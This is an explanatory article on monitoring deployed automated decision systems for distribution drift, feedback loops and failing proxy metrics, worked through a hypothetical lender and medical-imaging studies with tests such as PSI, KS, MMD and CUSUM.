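# Monitoring automated decision systems in use for drift, feedback loops and failing proxy metrics

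## What is monitored after launch, and the three ways a system can go wrong

Many organisations leave routine decisions to automated systems. Banks use them to score loan applicants, employers to sort job applications, hospitals to choose which patients receive extra care, and websites to rank posts or answer questions. These are deployed optimisation systems, which means they are in real use and their makers have tuned them to score well on a stated measure, such as the share of loans that borrowers repay.

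Tests before launch show how an automated decision system performs on past data. Monitoring measures the system while it is in use, so that somebody notices if it goes wrong in one of three ways. The people it deals with may change, or the same people may start to behave differently, which is called distribution drift. The system's decisions may alter the people and records from which it later learns, creating a feedback loop. The stated measure may also stop reflecting what the organisation cares about, which is the Goodhart effect.

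Monitoring after launch is patchy. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. There is also little evidence that monitoring works. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Among the 78 that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluated the monitor in live use.

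### The decision cycle

As an example, a hypothetical lender offers personal loans that borrowers repay in 24 monthly instalments. All figures here are invented. When someone applies, the lender records the inputs: income, existing debts and payment history. A model uses these to calculate a score, which is the estimated probability that the applicant will default within 12 months. A rule turns the score into a decision, approving anyone who scores below 12%. Whether the borrower then repays is the outcome, also called the label. The lender logs the inputs, score, decision and outcome, and trains a new version of the model on the log once a year.

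*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the same chain in general form. It also distinguishes a person's real circumstances from the recorded inputs and outcomes, which measure them imperfectly. The lender observes a credit file and later a series of payments, but never the person's ability to pay.

Engineers have long monitored software for uptime (the share of time the service is available), latency (how long it takes to respond) and error codes. All three can stay normal while the decisions get worse. Suppose the lender's data supplier starts sending monthly income in a field that used to hold annual income, so a salary of £30,000 arrives as £2,500. That is a valid number, so the model returns a score within milliseconds and no error appears, but the lender turns away people it would have approved the day before.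 Naveed and colleagues call such failures silent. They arise because a learned system's behaviour depends on its data and surroundings as well as its code.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates operational monitoring, which checks that the infrastructure delivers a consistent service, from functionality monitoring, which checks that the system still works as intended. Functionality is much harder to measure. Practitioners consulted for the paper complained that they lacked "ground truth", meaning reliable records of what the right answer turned out to be. The lender has to wait a year to learn the right answer.

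### Monitoring and audit

Monitoring in the ordinary sense is continuous and usually done by the people who run the system, whereas an audit is an occasional examination by people who don't run it. ERA, the European Union's railway agency, publishes a standard definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which describes an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering objective evidence and judging how far stated criteria are met. Auditors must not be responsible for what they audit, but they may work for the same organisation, since ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) cover both internal and external audits. The guidelines also list independence among the principles of auditing.

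US bank regulators make a similar distinction between monitoring and audit. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, ongoing monitoring evaluates whether a model performs as expected as products, clients and markets change. Internal audit evaluates whether the bank's practices for managing models are rigorous and whether staff follow them, and generally does not repeat the monitoring. The guidance is not enforceable and excludes generative and agentic AI, but the same division of labour applies to other systems. At the hypothetical lender, the credit team computes the default rate every week. An auditor might ask once a year whether the team computes it correctly, what happened after the last alarm, and whether the default rate was the right thing to watch.

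### What the lender wants, and when it finds out

The lender's model predicts default, which has a fairly settled usual definition. Under UK *Capital Requirements* legislation, a borrower is in default when a material debt is more than 90 days past due, or when the bank thinks full repayment unlikely without steps such as seizing security. Lenders have more choice over the period in which they count defaults. According to *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019), the most widely used credit scores rank people by their chance of falling at least 90 days behind within the next two years. *The loss optimisation of loan recovery decision times using forecast cash flows* (2020) gives a typical range of 6 to 24 months, and cautions that a short period may not capture how arrears develop.

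The hypothetical lender uses 12 months because it wants to retrain every year. But a borrower who first misses an instalment in month ten and never pays again will not be 90 days behind until month 13, so the log records that loan as a success.

The lender's target, meaning what it is really trying to achieve, is sound lending that borrowers can afford, which is also not quite the same as avoiding default. British law sets a similar standard. *CONC 5.2A Creditworthiness assessment*, in the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rulebook, requires firms to consider both the risk that the customer will not repay on time and the risk that repaying will harm the customer. Under these rules, a borrower should be able to repay without having to borrow more, miss other payments they are bound to make, or significantly damage their finances.

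These facts reach the lender at very different times:

| What the lender could learn | When it learns it |
|---|---|
| Inputs and score | On the day of application |
| Early arrears (an instalment 5 to 30 days late) | From about five weeks after paying out the loan |
| First possible default | About four months after paying out |
| Final 12-month label | Twelve months after paying out |
| Whether the borrower repaid in full | Two years after paying out, if all goes to plan |
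| Whether the loan was affordable | Only if the lender investigates |
| Whether a declined applicant would have repaid | Never, from its own records |

Early arrears appear much sooner than the final label, which makes them an attractive substitute, but they are also far more common than serious repayment trouble. *JevRisk* (2026) computed warning signs from the records of the lender Home Credit. It flagged 34.1% of cases for an instalment paid five or more days late, but only 6.7% for an earlier loan more than 30 days past due. Most people who pay late once are evidently not on the way to default.

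### Three kinds of drift

Drift has a compact description in terms of probabilities. Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. P(X) is then how common each kind of applicant or borrower is, P(Y) is how common default is overall, and P(Y|X) is the chance of default for someone with given inputs. The model is an estimate of P(Y|X). The three are tied together, because the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes splits in two ways:

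P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

Dolin and colleagues define each kind of drift by which probability distribution changes and which stays the same. In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. For example, a hospital may begin to serve an older population while the relationship between age and illness stays the same. In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. Their example is seasonal flu, which is more common in winter but causes the same symptoms as in summer. In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same case now calls for a different prediction. New clinical practice can cause this by changing outcomes for patients with a given record.

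Hypothetical figures for the lender show why the distinction matters. At launch, half of its borrowers have a stable income and half have a variable one. The model correctly predicts that 2% of the first group and 10% of the second will default.

| Situation | Share with variable income | Default, stable income | Default, variable income | Default overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 50% | 2% | 10% | 6% |
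| Covariate shift | 70% | 2% | 10% | 7.6% |
| Label shift | 52% | 4.2% | 19.2% | 12% |
| Concept drift | 50% | 2% | 16% | 9% |

Under covariate shift the lender loses more money, but every prediction is still right and the model needs no repair. In a real system, covariate shift can also bring in kinds of cases that were too rare in the training data for the model to predict well. Under concept drift the mix of borrowers does not change, so monitoring only the inputs will not detect the problem. The model still predicts 10% for people whose true rate is 16%, so the lender keeps approving loans that its own 12% rule should exclude.

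In the label-shift row, defaulters become twice as common, but defaulters and repayers each look the same as before. This raises P(Y|X) for both groups of borrowers and multiplies everyone's odds of default by about 2.1. Because the factor is the same for everyone, the model still ranks borrowers in the right order, but its probabilities are too low, and the same cut-off now corresponds to a higher risk of default.

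Pure cases like these are rare, and definitions of concept drift vary. Dolin and colleagues hold P(X) fixed in their definition, while Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, use the term for any change in the process that generates the data. For monitoring, the most useful definition is a change in P(Y|X), whether or not anything else changes.

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reports practitioners' experience that much drift is harmless and that some failures never show up as detectable drift. Drift is harmful when it worsens a chosen measure of performance by more than a tolerance fixed beforehand. For instance, the lender might tolerate a gap of one percentage point between predicted and actual default rates. It can check this gap only once it has the outcomes, which arrive a year after the inputs.

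### Feedback, proxies and the Goodhart effect

The definitions of drift don't specify its cause, which is sometimes the system itself. Suppose the lender charges more interest to approved borrowers with high scores. Their instalments rise, and some borrowers who would have managed at the ordinary rate default. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, use this case to introduce performativity, the causal effect of a prediction on the outcome it predicts or on the data that follow. As Pagan and colleagues point out, a feedback loop also requires the affected outcome to return to the system, for example as training data. In this case, the lender trains next year's model on the defaults, the model rates these borrowers as riskier than before, and the lender raises their rate again.

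The third failure concerns the measure. Default within 12 months is a proxy metric, which the lender counts in place of a target it cannot easily count. It is a reasonable proxy to start with. The FCA's *Assessing creditworthiness in consumer credit* (2017) notes that lenders only profit if enough customers repay, which on the whole protects customers too. But some customers are profitable even though they cannot afford the loan, because they pay every instalment by cutting back on food or falling behind on other payments. The regulator argued that firms may be motivated to lend to these customers unless a rule makes firms consider affordability.

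A gap of this sort can stay small for years if nobody tries to improve the proxy itself. The Goodhart effect is the weakening of the link between proxy and target once someone does. Suppose the lender's managers try to cut 12-month default and find that collecting instalments automatically on payday lowers it from 6% to 4%. A survey would show that the share of borrowers who missed another bill, or borrowed again to keep up, had risen from 10% to 18%. The lender has improved its measure by getting paid before other creditors, but its customers are worse off.

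Feedback and the Goodhart effect overlap, since applicants who learn what a model rewards may change their behaviour to suit it. But Kehrenberg and colleagues warn against treating performativity and Goodhart's law as the same thing. When a navigation system sends every driver down the same quiet road, the road jams and the system's prediction turns out wrong, even though no driver was trying to manipulate the system.

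### When one failure looks like another

Suppose the lender then tightens its approval rule from 12% to 9%. Most applicants with variable incomes score around 10%, so it turns most of them down. Brokers notice and start sending such people elsewhere. Six months later, people with variable incomes make up 30% of applicants, down from half.

On a chart of inputs, this appears as a change in P(X) and looks the same as a change with an outside cause. For example, a large employer of casual workers might have closed, or a competitor might have launched a product for the self-employed. Pagan and colleagues describe the same mechanism in college admissions, where a group admitted at low rates in one round may be discouraged from applying in the next. They also note that the mechanism can be hard to detect. Once non-native speakers stop using a speech recogniser that works badly for them, its makers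 receive recordings only from the people it works well for.

The lender's other failures also produce figures that could have an ordinary cause. If higher interest rates push default among variable-income borrowers from 10% to 16%, the figures match the concept-drift row of the table above, but a weak economy could have produced the same figures. The fall in default after the switch to payday collection could be mistaken for an economic recovery.

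Fybish and Susnjak call drift from outside the system exogenous and drift caused by the system endogenous, and they show that endogenous drift can be either covariate shift or a change in P(Y|X). *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) calls the two kinds intrinsic and performative drift, and notes that one system may have both. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) models this mixture with a weight between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the change comes from outside and may vary over time.

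If the lender's staff wrongly blame the economy for the missing applicants, they will probably choose the wrong fix and retrain the model on recent data. That data includes fewer people with variable incomes, and repayment records for even fewer, because the lender only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. The new model's estimates for these applicants become less reliable, and the log contains less and less evidence that could show the 9% rule was a mistake.

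## Detecting changes in inputs and scores

The hypothetical lender waits a year to learn whether a borrower defaults, but it has the application and the score on the first day. Most monitoring therefore starts with these inputs and scores. The lender compares them with reference data from a period when it judged the system to be working, and investigates any difference too large to be due to chance.

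### Comparing recent cases with reference cases

To check a single variable, such as the score, the lender chooses a reference period, say the model's first six months. It divides the scores from that period into bands, usually so that each band holds the same share of cases, and calculates what share of recent cases falls into each band. A formula reduces the differences between the two sets of shares to one number, which the lender compares with a threshold. If the number exceeds the threshold, somebody has to find out which bands changed and why.

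The lender must keep the same bands throughout. If it reset them each month to hold equal shares of recent cases, each band's share would stay the same and the comparison would not show the change. The reference period usually stays fixed too, although some teams move it forward over time.

Changes in the inputs can cancel out in the score, so both need to be checked. In *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (2023), du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues describe a case in which a change in one attribute lowers applicants' predicted risk while a change in another raises it. The average predicted risk barely moves, and an analyst who looks only at that average wrongly concludes that the population is stable.

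The alarm threshold is the hardest part to get right. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) points out that the reference period contains no drift by definition, so it has no examples of what an alarm should catch.

### The population stability index

Lenders mostly use the population stability index, or PSI. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace it to a 1994 textbook on credit scoring by E. M. Lewis. If p is a band's share of recent cases and q is its share of reference cases, then

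PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p / q)

where the sum runs over all the bands. When a band grows, both factors are positive, and when it shrinks, both are negative. Either way the product is positive, so gains in one band never offset losses in another. PSI is zero only if every share is the same as before.

Lewis suggested taking no action when the PSI is below 0.10, investigating when it is from 0.10 to 0.25, and possibly rebuilding the model when it is higher. These thresholds have spread well beyond banking. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives a similar rule with 0.2 in place of 0.25.

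Suppose the lender divides its borrowers into five score bands, each with 20% of the reference cases. All the figures are invented.

| Average predicted default in the band | Reference share | Recent share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 15% | 0.0144 |
| 4% | 20% | 18% | 0.0021 |
| 6% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 8% | 20% | 22% | 0.0019 |
| 10% | 20% | 25% | 0.0112 |
| All bands | 100% | 100% | 0.0296 |

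The PSI is 0.030, which is "stable" by the rule of thumb. But borrowers have become riskier, and the average predicted default rate has risen from 6% to about 6.5%. If the shares had moved the other way, with 25% in the safest band and 15% in the riskiest, the PSI would be the same. The index measures how far the shares have moved but not in which direction, so the lender should always look at the bands as well.

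PSI also cannot be calculated when a band is empty, because the logarithm is then undefined. Some software sets the term for that band to zero, so a group of customers who disappear adds nothing to the index. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence for data with small categories. This related measure compares each of the two shares with their average, so it can handle an empty band.

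### Why sample size matters

Under Lewis's thresholds, a PSI of 0.030 means the same thing whether it comes from 100 borrowers or 10,000. But a random sample rarely matches the reference exactly, and smaller samples tend to differ from it more. If the population has not changed and the reference shares are known exactly, n × PSI, where n is the number of recent cases, approximately follows a chi-square distribution. With five bands, n × PSI then exceeds 9.49 about 5% of the time.

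In the example, n × PSI is 296 for 10,000 borrowers, so chance is not a plausible explanation. For 100 borrowers it is only 3.0, which could easily be chance.

The population may still have changed. If the shares had moved this far, n × PSI would exceed 9.49 in only about a quarter of samples of 100 borrowers. The lender would need roughly 410 borrowers to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Ba suggests requiring at least an 80% chance of detecting the smallest change that matters. With a lower chance, the lender can conclude very little if the test raises no alarm.

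These calculations treat the reference shares as exact. If the shares come from a sample of m cases, the correct multiplier is nm/(n + m) instead of n. For samples of equal size, this halves the two figures to 148 and 1.5. In Ba's simulations with five bands and equal samples, using n raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32%.

Fixed thresholds don't account for any of this. In a December 2025 revision of their paper, Potgieter and colleagues simulated how often PSI would reach 0.25, the level at which a lender would rebuild its model. They drew a million samples for each combination of sample size and number of bands, first with no change in the population and then with a change whose true PSI was 0.10.

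| Recent cases | No change, 5 bands | No change, 10 bands | True PSI 0.10, 5 bands | True PSI 0.10, 10 bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 25.1% |
| 200 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| 500 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

With 50 cases and ten bands, a lender would rebuild a sound model almost a quarter of the time. Samples this small occur in banking, where some corporate loan portfolios have fewer than 100 borrowers.

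Potgieter and colleagues also criticise the rule because it almost never triggered a rebuild in the larger samples, even though the population had changed. This criticism is less convincing. With a true PSI of 0.10, a large sample should give a value close to 0.10, which is at the bottom of Lewis's "investigate" range and too low to trigger a rebuild. The lack of rebuilds is a fault only if a change of that size justifies a new model, and the simulation cannot show whether it does.

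PSI raises false alarms in small samples because it averages about (B − 1)/n even when nothing has changed, where B is the number of bands and n is the number of cases. For ten bands and 50 cases, that average is 0.18. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring without drift on census data with 14 variables, using ten bands and a threshold of 0.2. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200 cases a day.

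### Testing against a tolerance

The chi-square test adjusts for sample size but creates a different problem. With enough data, it will flag any change at all, however trivial. Potgieter and colleagues propose testing whether the change exceeds a tolerance that the lender has stated beforehand, such as two percentage points in any band. Their measure, the population resemblance statistic or PRS, is close to PSI in value when changes are small:

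PRS = Σ (p − q)² / q

The lender calculates the largest PRS that would be plausible if the bands had moved by the full tolerance. A result above that limit is "red" and means a new model is needed. Below a second, lower limit, a change of some multiple of the tolerance, such as twice, would be unlikely, and the result is "green". Results between the two limits are "amber" and mean closer monitoring is needed.

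In the example, PRS is 0.029, so n × PRS is 290 for 10,000 borrowers. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the upper limit is about 115, so the result is red. With a tolerance of five points, the limit is about 580, so the same data give no reason to rebuild. The result now depends, as it should, on how large a change the lender considers important.

The lender still has to choose the tolerance. One way is to work back from the largest change in the average predicted default rate that it would accept. Potgieter and colleagues show that if no band's share moves by more than the tolerance, this average changes by at most the tolerance times the sum of the bands' default rates. Here the rates add up to 30%, so a tolerance of two percentage points limits the change to 0.6 points.

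Their own recommendation is different and undoes much of the benefit, because it sets the tolerance as a multiple of the sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. For five equal bands and their suggested settings, the red limit for n × PRS is about 12.9 whatever the sample size, which makes the procedure a stricter version of the ordinary chi-square test. In one of their examples, with 10,000 borrowers in 20 bands, the procedure calls for a new model even though no band's share had moved by more than 0.72 percentage points. A tolerance based on business consequences would avoid this.

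### Tests that do not need bands

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test takes a single ordered variable, such as income, and does not require the lender to choose bands. For every value x, it computes the share of reference cases at or below x and the same share of recent cases. The result is the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F_reference(x) − F_recent(x)|

In the example, 60% of reference borrowers and 53% of recent ones fall in the three safest bands. No other cut-off between bands gives a larger gap, so D is 7 percentage points. A gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.9 points with two samples of 10,000, or about 19 points with two samples of 100.

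Like the chi-square test, KS reacts to trivial changes in large samples. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, men make up 50% of clients when a model is built and 50.5% later. With 100,000 clients, the test rejects the hypothesis that the proportion is unchanged, with a p-value of 0.15%. The standard KS test is also unsuitable for unordered categories, such as whether someone applied online, by phone or at a branch.

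A more serious limitation is that KS compares the distribution of only one variable at a time. Suppose high debts used to go with high incomes and now go with low ones, while the overall distributions of income and debt stay the same. Separate tests on income and debt will not detect the change, even though many borrowers are in a much worse position.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such a change because it takes in all the variables together. It relies on a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two cases from near 0 for very different ones to 1 for identical ones. In the version that Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, used to compare images, the similarity of cases x and y is exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The test then computes

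MMD² = average similarity within the reference cases + average similarity within the recent cases − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

If both groups come from the same population, the result should be close to zero. To judge whether it is too large, the analyst pools the cases, repeatedly splits them at random, and counts how often a split gives a value at least as high.

MMD depends heavily on the kernel and on how the lender scales its variables. If income is in pounds and missed payments are a count from 0 to 5, income will dominate the result. Rabanser and colleagues also note that the method becomes slow on large datasets and loses power when there are many variables. In Singh's simulation, MMD with default settings never detected a shift in age, even one of 20 years, while KS detected the largest shift on 90% of the days after it began. The ranking is tentative because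 the study is small and KS produced fewer false alarms than its 5% significance level implies. Still, the simulation shows that a general-purpose test can miss a large change in a single variable.

A classifier two-sample test trains a second model to tell recent cases from reference cases. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) sets out the procedure. The analyst labels reference cases 0 and recent cases 1, shuffles them, and sets some aside. The analyst then trains a classifier on the rest and uses it to predict the labels of the cases set aside. If the two groups come from the same population, its accuracy should be about 50%. Accuracy well above 50% means the cases have changed.

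The best possible classifier using only the score bands from the example would guess "recent" for the two riskiest bands and "reference" for the two safest, and would be right 53.5% of the time. With 10,000 test cases, accuracy above about 50.8% is significant at the 5% level, so the test would detect the change. With 100 test cases, the threshold rises to about 58%, so the test would usually miss the change.

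The test can pick up complicated patterns, but it needs data for both training and testing, so *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) considers it unsuitable for small datasets. It will also miss some changes if the classifier is too simple. But the analyst can see which variables the classifier relied on and which cases it rated most likely to be recent. If the lender's supplier has started sending monthly income in the annual income field, the implausibly low incomes will stand out.

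### When a detectable change does no harm

A significant result from any of these tests shows only that the data have changed. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a detectable change from a task-relevant change, which affects the information the system uses to produce its outputs, and from a harmful change, which worsens a particular measure of performance.

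A change in inputs can be detectable without being relevant to the task. Suppose that in a simple credit model, £2 of extra income offsets £1 of extra debt. If everyone's income rises by £2,000 and everyone's debt by £1,000, both inputs clearly shift, but every score stays the same.

Badea and colleagues tested monitors on changes that don't affect a model's outputs, using two neural networks that check chest X-rays for five conditions. Each network turns an image into 1,024 internal numbers, called a representation, and a final layer combines these into the outputs. The researchers calculated changes to the representation that the final layer cancels out, and applied them at three strengths to each network. All 18 outputs stayed the same apart from rounding error. A monitor that applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to a summary of the representation raised an alarm in all six cases, while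 one that applied it to the outputs for the five conditions raised none.

They also altered the images in 30 ways, applying ten kinds of change, such as blur, rotation and brightness, at three levels each. Across both networks, the representation monitor raised an alarm for 97% of the altered sets and the output monitor for 52%. On unaltered images, each monitor raised one or two false alarms in 30 tests per network.

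To find out which signals could warn of harm, the researchers measured harm as the worsening of the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. They used each signal to predict the harm from each alteration, based on data from the other network and the other nine kinds of alteration. The shift in average predicted probabilities worked best, with an average error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for a baseline that ignored the signals and always predicted the average harm. Neither of the two signals based on the representation beat that baseline.

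The order changed when they measured harm as loss of AUC, the chance that a network ranks a patient with a condition above one without it. MMD on the representation then predicted harm best, and the shift in average probabilities did worse than the baseline. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but the result fits how the measures work, since raising every predicted probability by the same amount changes the Brier score but not the ranking of patients.

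The harm results are limited because neither network reached the minimum AUC of 0.75 that the researchers had set beforehand, and because the image changes were artificial. The researchers repeated the experiment with two better-performing networks of other designs, and the representation monitor again raised alarms for all six changes that did not affect the outputs. In this repeat, it also failed to detect any of the six shifts that the researchers deliberately made to the outputs, even those that made the predictions worse. The output monitor detected the four larger shifts.

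### Drift without a visible fall in performance

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a real rather than simulated change, the arrival of COVID-19. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020, and a network that identifies 14 findings. A monitor based on both the images and the network's outputs detected the drift after a delay, but the network's average AUC hardly changed.

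The drift may have been harmless. Kore and colleagues instead conclude that overall performance is a poor way to detect drift and that hospitals should monitor the inputs too. Both can be true, since a measure of performance is not meant to react to harmless changes. But the AUC could have missed some harm. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUC could not show whether the network failed to recognise the new disease. The correct answers came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and drift could also have affected that software. In a separate experiment, the researchers changed the mix of patients from different hospital sites, and overall measures moved by less than 3% while results for individual findings moved more.

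Input monitoring had weaknesses too. When the researchers added extra male patients to samples of 500 images, the monitor never raised an alarm, even when the extra men made up half of the sample. With 4,000 images, it raised one once they made up 40%. It was also much more sensitive to increases in some groups than in others. An extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, compared with 30% for patients over 65. A small clinic could wait months for enough images and still miss a change in who its patients are.

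Even when performance is steady, knowing about drift can help an organisation keep measuring it accurately. Kore and colleagues imagine a hospital that checks a model's answers for 90 men and 10 women each month, to match its mix of patients. If most of its patients are later women, and the model makes more mistakes with women, the monthly check will keep showing the old error rate until the hospital changes the sample.

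### Choosing what to monitor

Different comparisons suit different purposes, and for the lender they might look like this:

| What the lender wants to know | What to compare | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the data are arriving correctly | Each input separately, using PSI or KS | Changes in how inputs combine |
| Whether the mix of applicants has changed | All inputs together, using MMD or a classifier | Large changes in a single input, if the settings are poor |
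| Whether the model's decisions are changing | Scores and approval rates | Input changes that cancel out |
| Whether the predictions are still right | Predictions and actual repayments | Anything too recent to have an outcome |

Comparing scores takes little computation and often works well. Rabanser and colleagues found that tests on a model's outputs performed best across the image changes they tried. In the hospital study, monitoring the outputs alone was nearly as sensitive as monitoring the outputs and images together. But stable scores do not prove that a model is still accurate, because concept drift can leave both the inputs and the scores unchanged.

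Badea and colleagues recommend that the response depend on the type of alarm. If the inputs have changed but the outputs have not, staff should check equipment, data processing and where the cases come from. They should withdraw or recalibrate the model only if there is further evidence, such as a change in outputs or a fall in measured performance, or if a rule agreed beforehand requires it.

Sometimes the way a population is measured changes while the population itself stays the same. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a model treats people with more than two recent credit enquiries as high risk. A new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit file for a marketing campaign, which adds an enquiry to every record. People now look riskier, although they have not changed. PSI can detect the shift in the number of enquiries but not its cause.

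An outside supplier can cause the same problem by updating its software. Suppose the lender pays a company for an AI model that reads bank statements and estimates income, and the company installs a new version without telling its customers. Estimated incomes rise overnight, as if better-paid people had started to apply. To tell whether the applicants or the model changed, the lender can keep a few hundred old statements and run them through the service every week. Since the statements stay the same, any change in the estimates must come from the service. If the supplier's model gives slightly different answers each time it runs, the lender first needs to measure that variation.

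An update can do harm even if the new estimates are more accurate. For example, the old version may have left out irregular earnings, so that a self-employed person with an estimated income of £20,000 really earned £25,000. The lender's credit model learned from those estimates how often people "on £20,000" repay. Once the service counts all earnings, the people it puts at £20,000 really do earn that amount. They are more likely to default than the earlier group, so the model underestimates their risk. The lender can run the stored applications through its credit model with the old and the new estimates and count how many decisions change. That takes an afternoon, but the lender has to wait for repayments to find out which decisions were better.

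## Detecting a fall in performance when outcomes are late or scarce

To measure whether a model is getting worse, the lender has to compare the model's outputs with the right answers. For some outputs, a trained employee can work out the answer by hand, such as an applicant's income, which the AI model estimates from bank statements. For others, such as the probability of default, the lender has to wait to see whether borrowers repay.

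Suppose 3,200 statements arrive each week and staff check a random 200. They count an estimate as an error if it differs from their own figure by more than 10%. In the reference period they checked 5,000 statements and found errors in 8%. These figures, and all later ones for the lender, are invented.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Every Monday, the lender could test whether last week's error rate was above 8%, using a 5% false-alarm rate. If nothing has changed, the chance of no false alarm is 95% in any one week and 0.95⁵², or about 7%, over 52 independent weeks. The lender therefore has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and should expect two or three.

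It could divide the 5% among the 52 tests, which is called a Bonferroni correction. Each test then has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, and the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is at most 5%. But each test is also less sensitive. To keep an 80% chance of noticing a given rise in a single week, staff would have to check about two and a half times as many statements.

Some teams recompute the error rate each week from all the checks so far. False alarms then build up more slowly because the tests share data, but they still build up. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with an ordinary confidence bound designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met that standard when they computed it once, but when they recomputed it as new cases arrived, the chance that it had been wrong at least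 once soon passed 10%. A Bonferroni correction would fix this too, but it is stricter than necessary here because it ignores the overlap between the tests.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

Factories have dealt with this problem for a century by using control charts. A control chart plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when a value falls outside set limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the normal average. With 200 checks a week, the lender's error rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so the upper limit is 14%.

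The chart treats each week separately, so it is good at catching sudden jumps but poor at catching small, lasting changes. If the error rate rose to 10% and stayed there, with the same spread, the chart would take 44 weeks on average to raise an alarm.

The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from one week to the next. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, apply it to medical images. For upward changes, the recursion is

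Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ − k)

where xᵢ is this week's value, μ is the normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. An alarm follows when S exceeds a threshold h. Common settings are half a standard deviation for k and four standard deviations for h, which for the lender means one point and eight points.

A week with an 11% error rate adds 11 − 8 − 1 = 2 points to the sum, and a week at 8.5% subtracts half a point. At a steady 10%, the sum grows by about a point a week and passes eight after eight or nine weeks. If nothing changes, most weeks reduce the sum. The maximum in the formula keeps it from falling below zero, so a long run of low error rates can't hide a later problem. With these settings, the lender would get a false alarm about once every six and a half years. Zamzmi and colleagues note that lowering k or h speeds up detection but causes more false alarms.

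A version called risk-adjusted CUSUM allows for changes in the mix of cases. Suppose the lender wants to know whether everyone's odds of default have doubled. For a borrower with predicted probability p, a default adds ln 2 − ln(1 + p) to the sum and a repayment subtracts ln(1 + p). A default adds 0.67 if the borrower's predicted risk was 2% and 0.60 if it was 10%, while a repayment subtracts 0.02 or 0.10 respectively. If the lender merely attracts more borrowers with variable incomes, defaults rise but so do the predictions, and the sum stays low.

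This version has no simple formula for the alarm threshold. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated 5,000 histories without any change and chose the threshold that about 5% of them crossed. They monitored two AI products that read chest X-rays, comparing the products' findings with those expected from each patient's age and sex. Since they did not use true diagnoses, their charts could detect a change in the products' behaviour but not a loss of accuracy.

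### A test that stays valid at every look

CUSUM treats the normal average as known, but the lender's 8% is an estimate from 5,000 checks. The test that Podkopaev and Ramdas propose allows for that uncertainty and lets the lender look as often as it likes. It has three parts:

- an upper bound U on the risk in the reference period, where risk means the average loss and here is simply the error rate
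- a lower bound Lₜ on the running risk, meaning the average risk over all t cases since monitoring began
- the lender's tolerance for an increase in risk.

The test raises an alarm when Lₜ > U + tolerance. The lender computes U only once, so an ordinary confidence bound is enough. It recomputes Lₜ with every new batch, so Lₜ must be time-uniform, meaning the chance that it is ever too high stays below a stated level.

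For the reference period, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

U = observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With n = 5,000 and a 2.5% chance δ of being wrong, the added margin is 1.9 points, so U is 9.9%. If the lender tolerates a two-point increase, it raises an alarm only when the lower bound exceeds 11.9%. Allowing another 2.5% chance that the lower bound is wrong keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, however long monitoring goes on. The guarantee requires independent cases and a loss with a fixed maximum, but it holds for any kind of drift.

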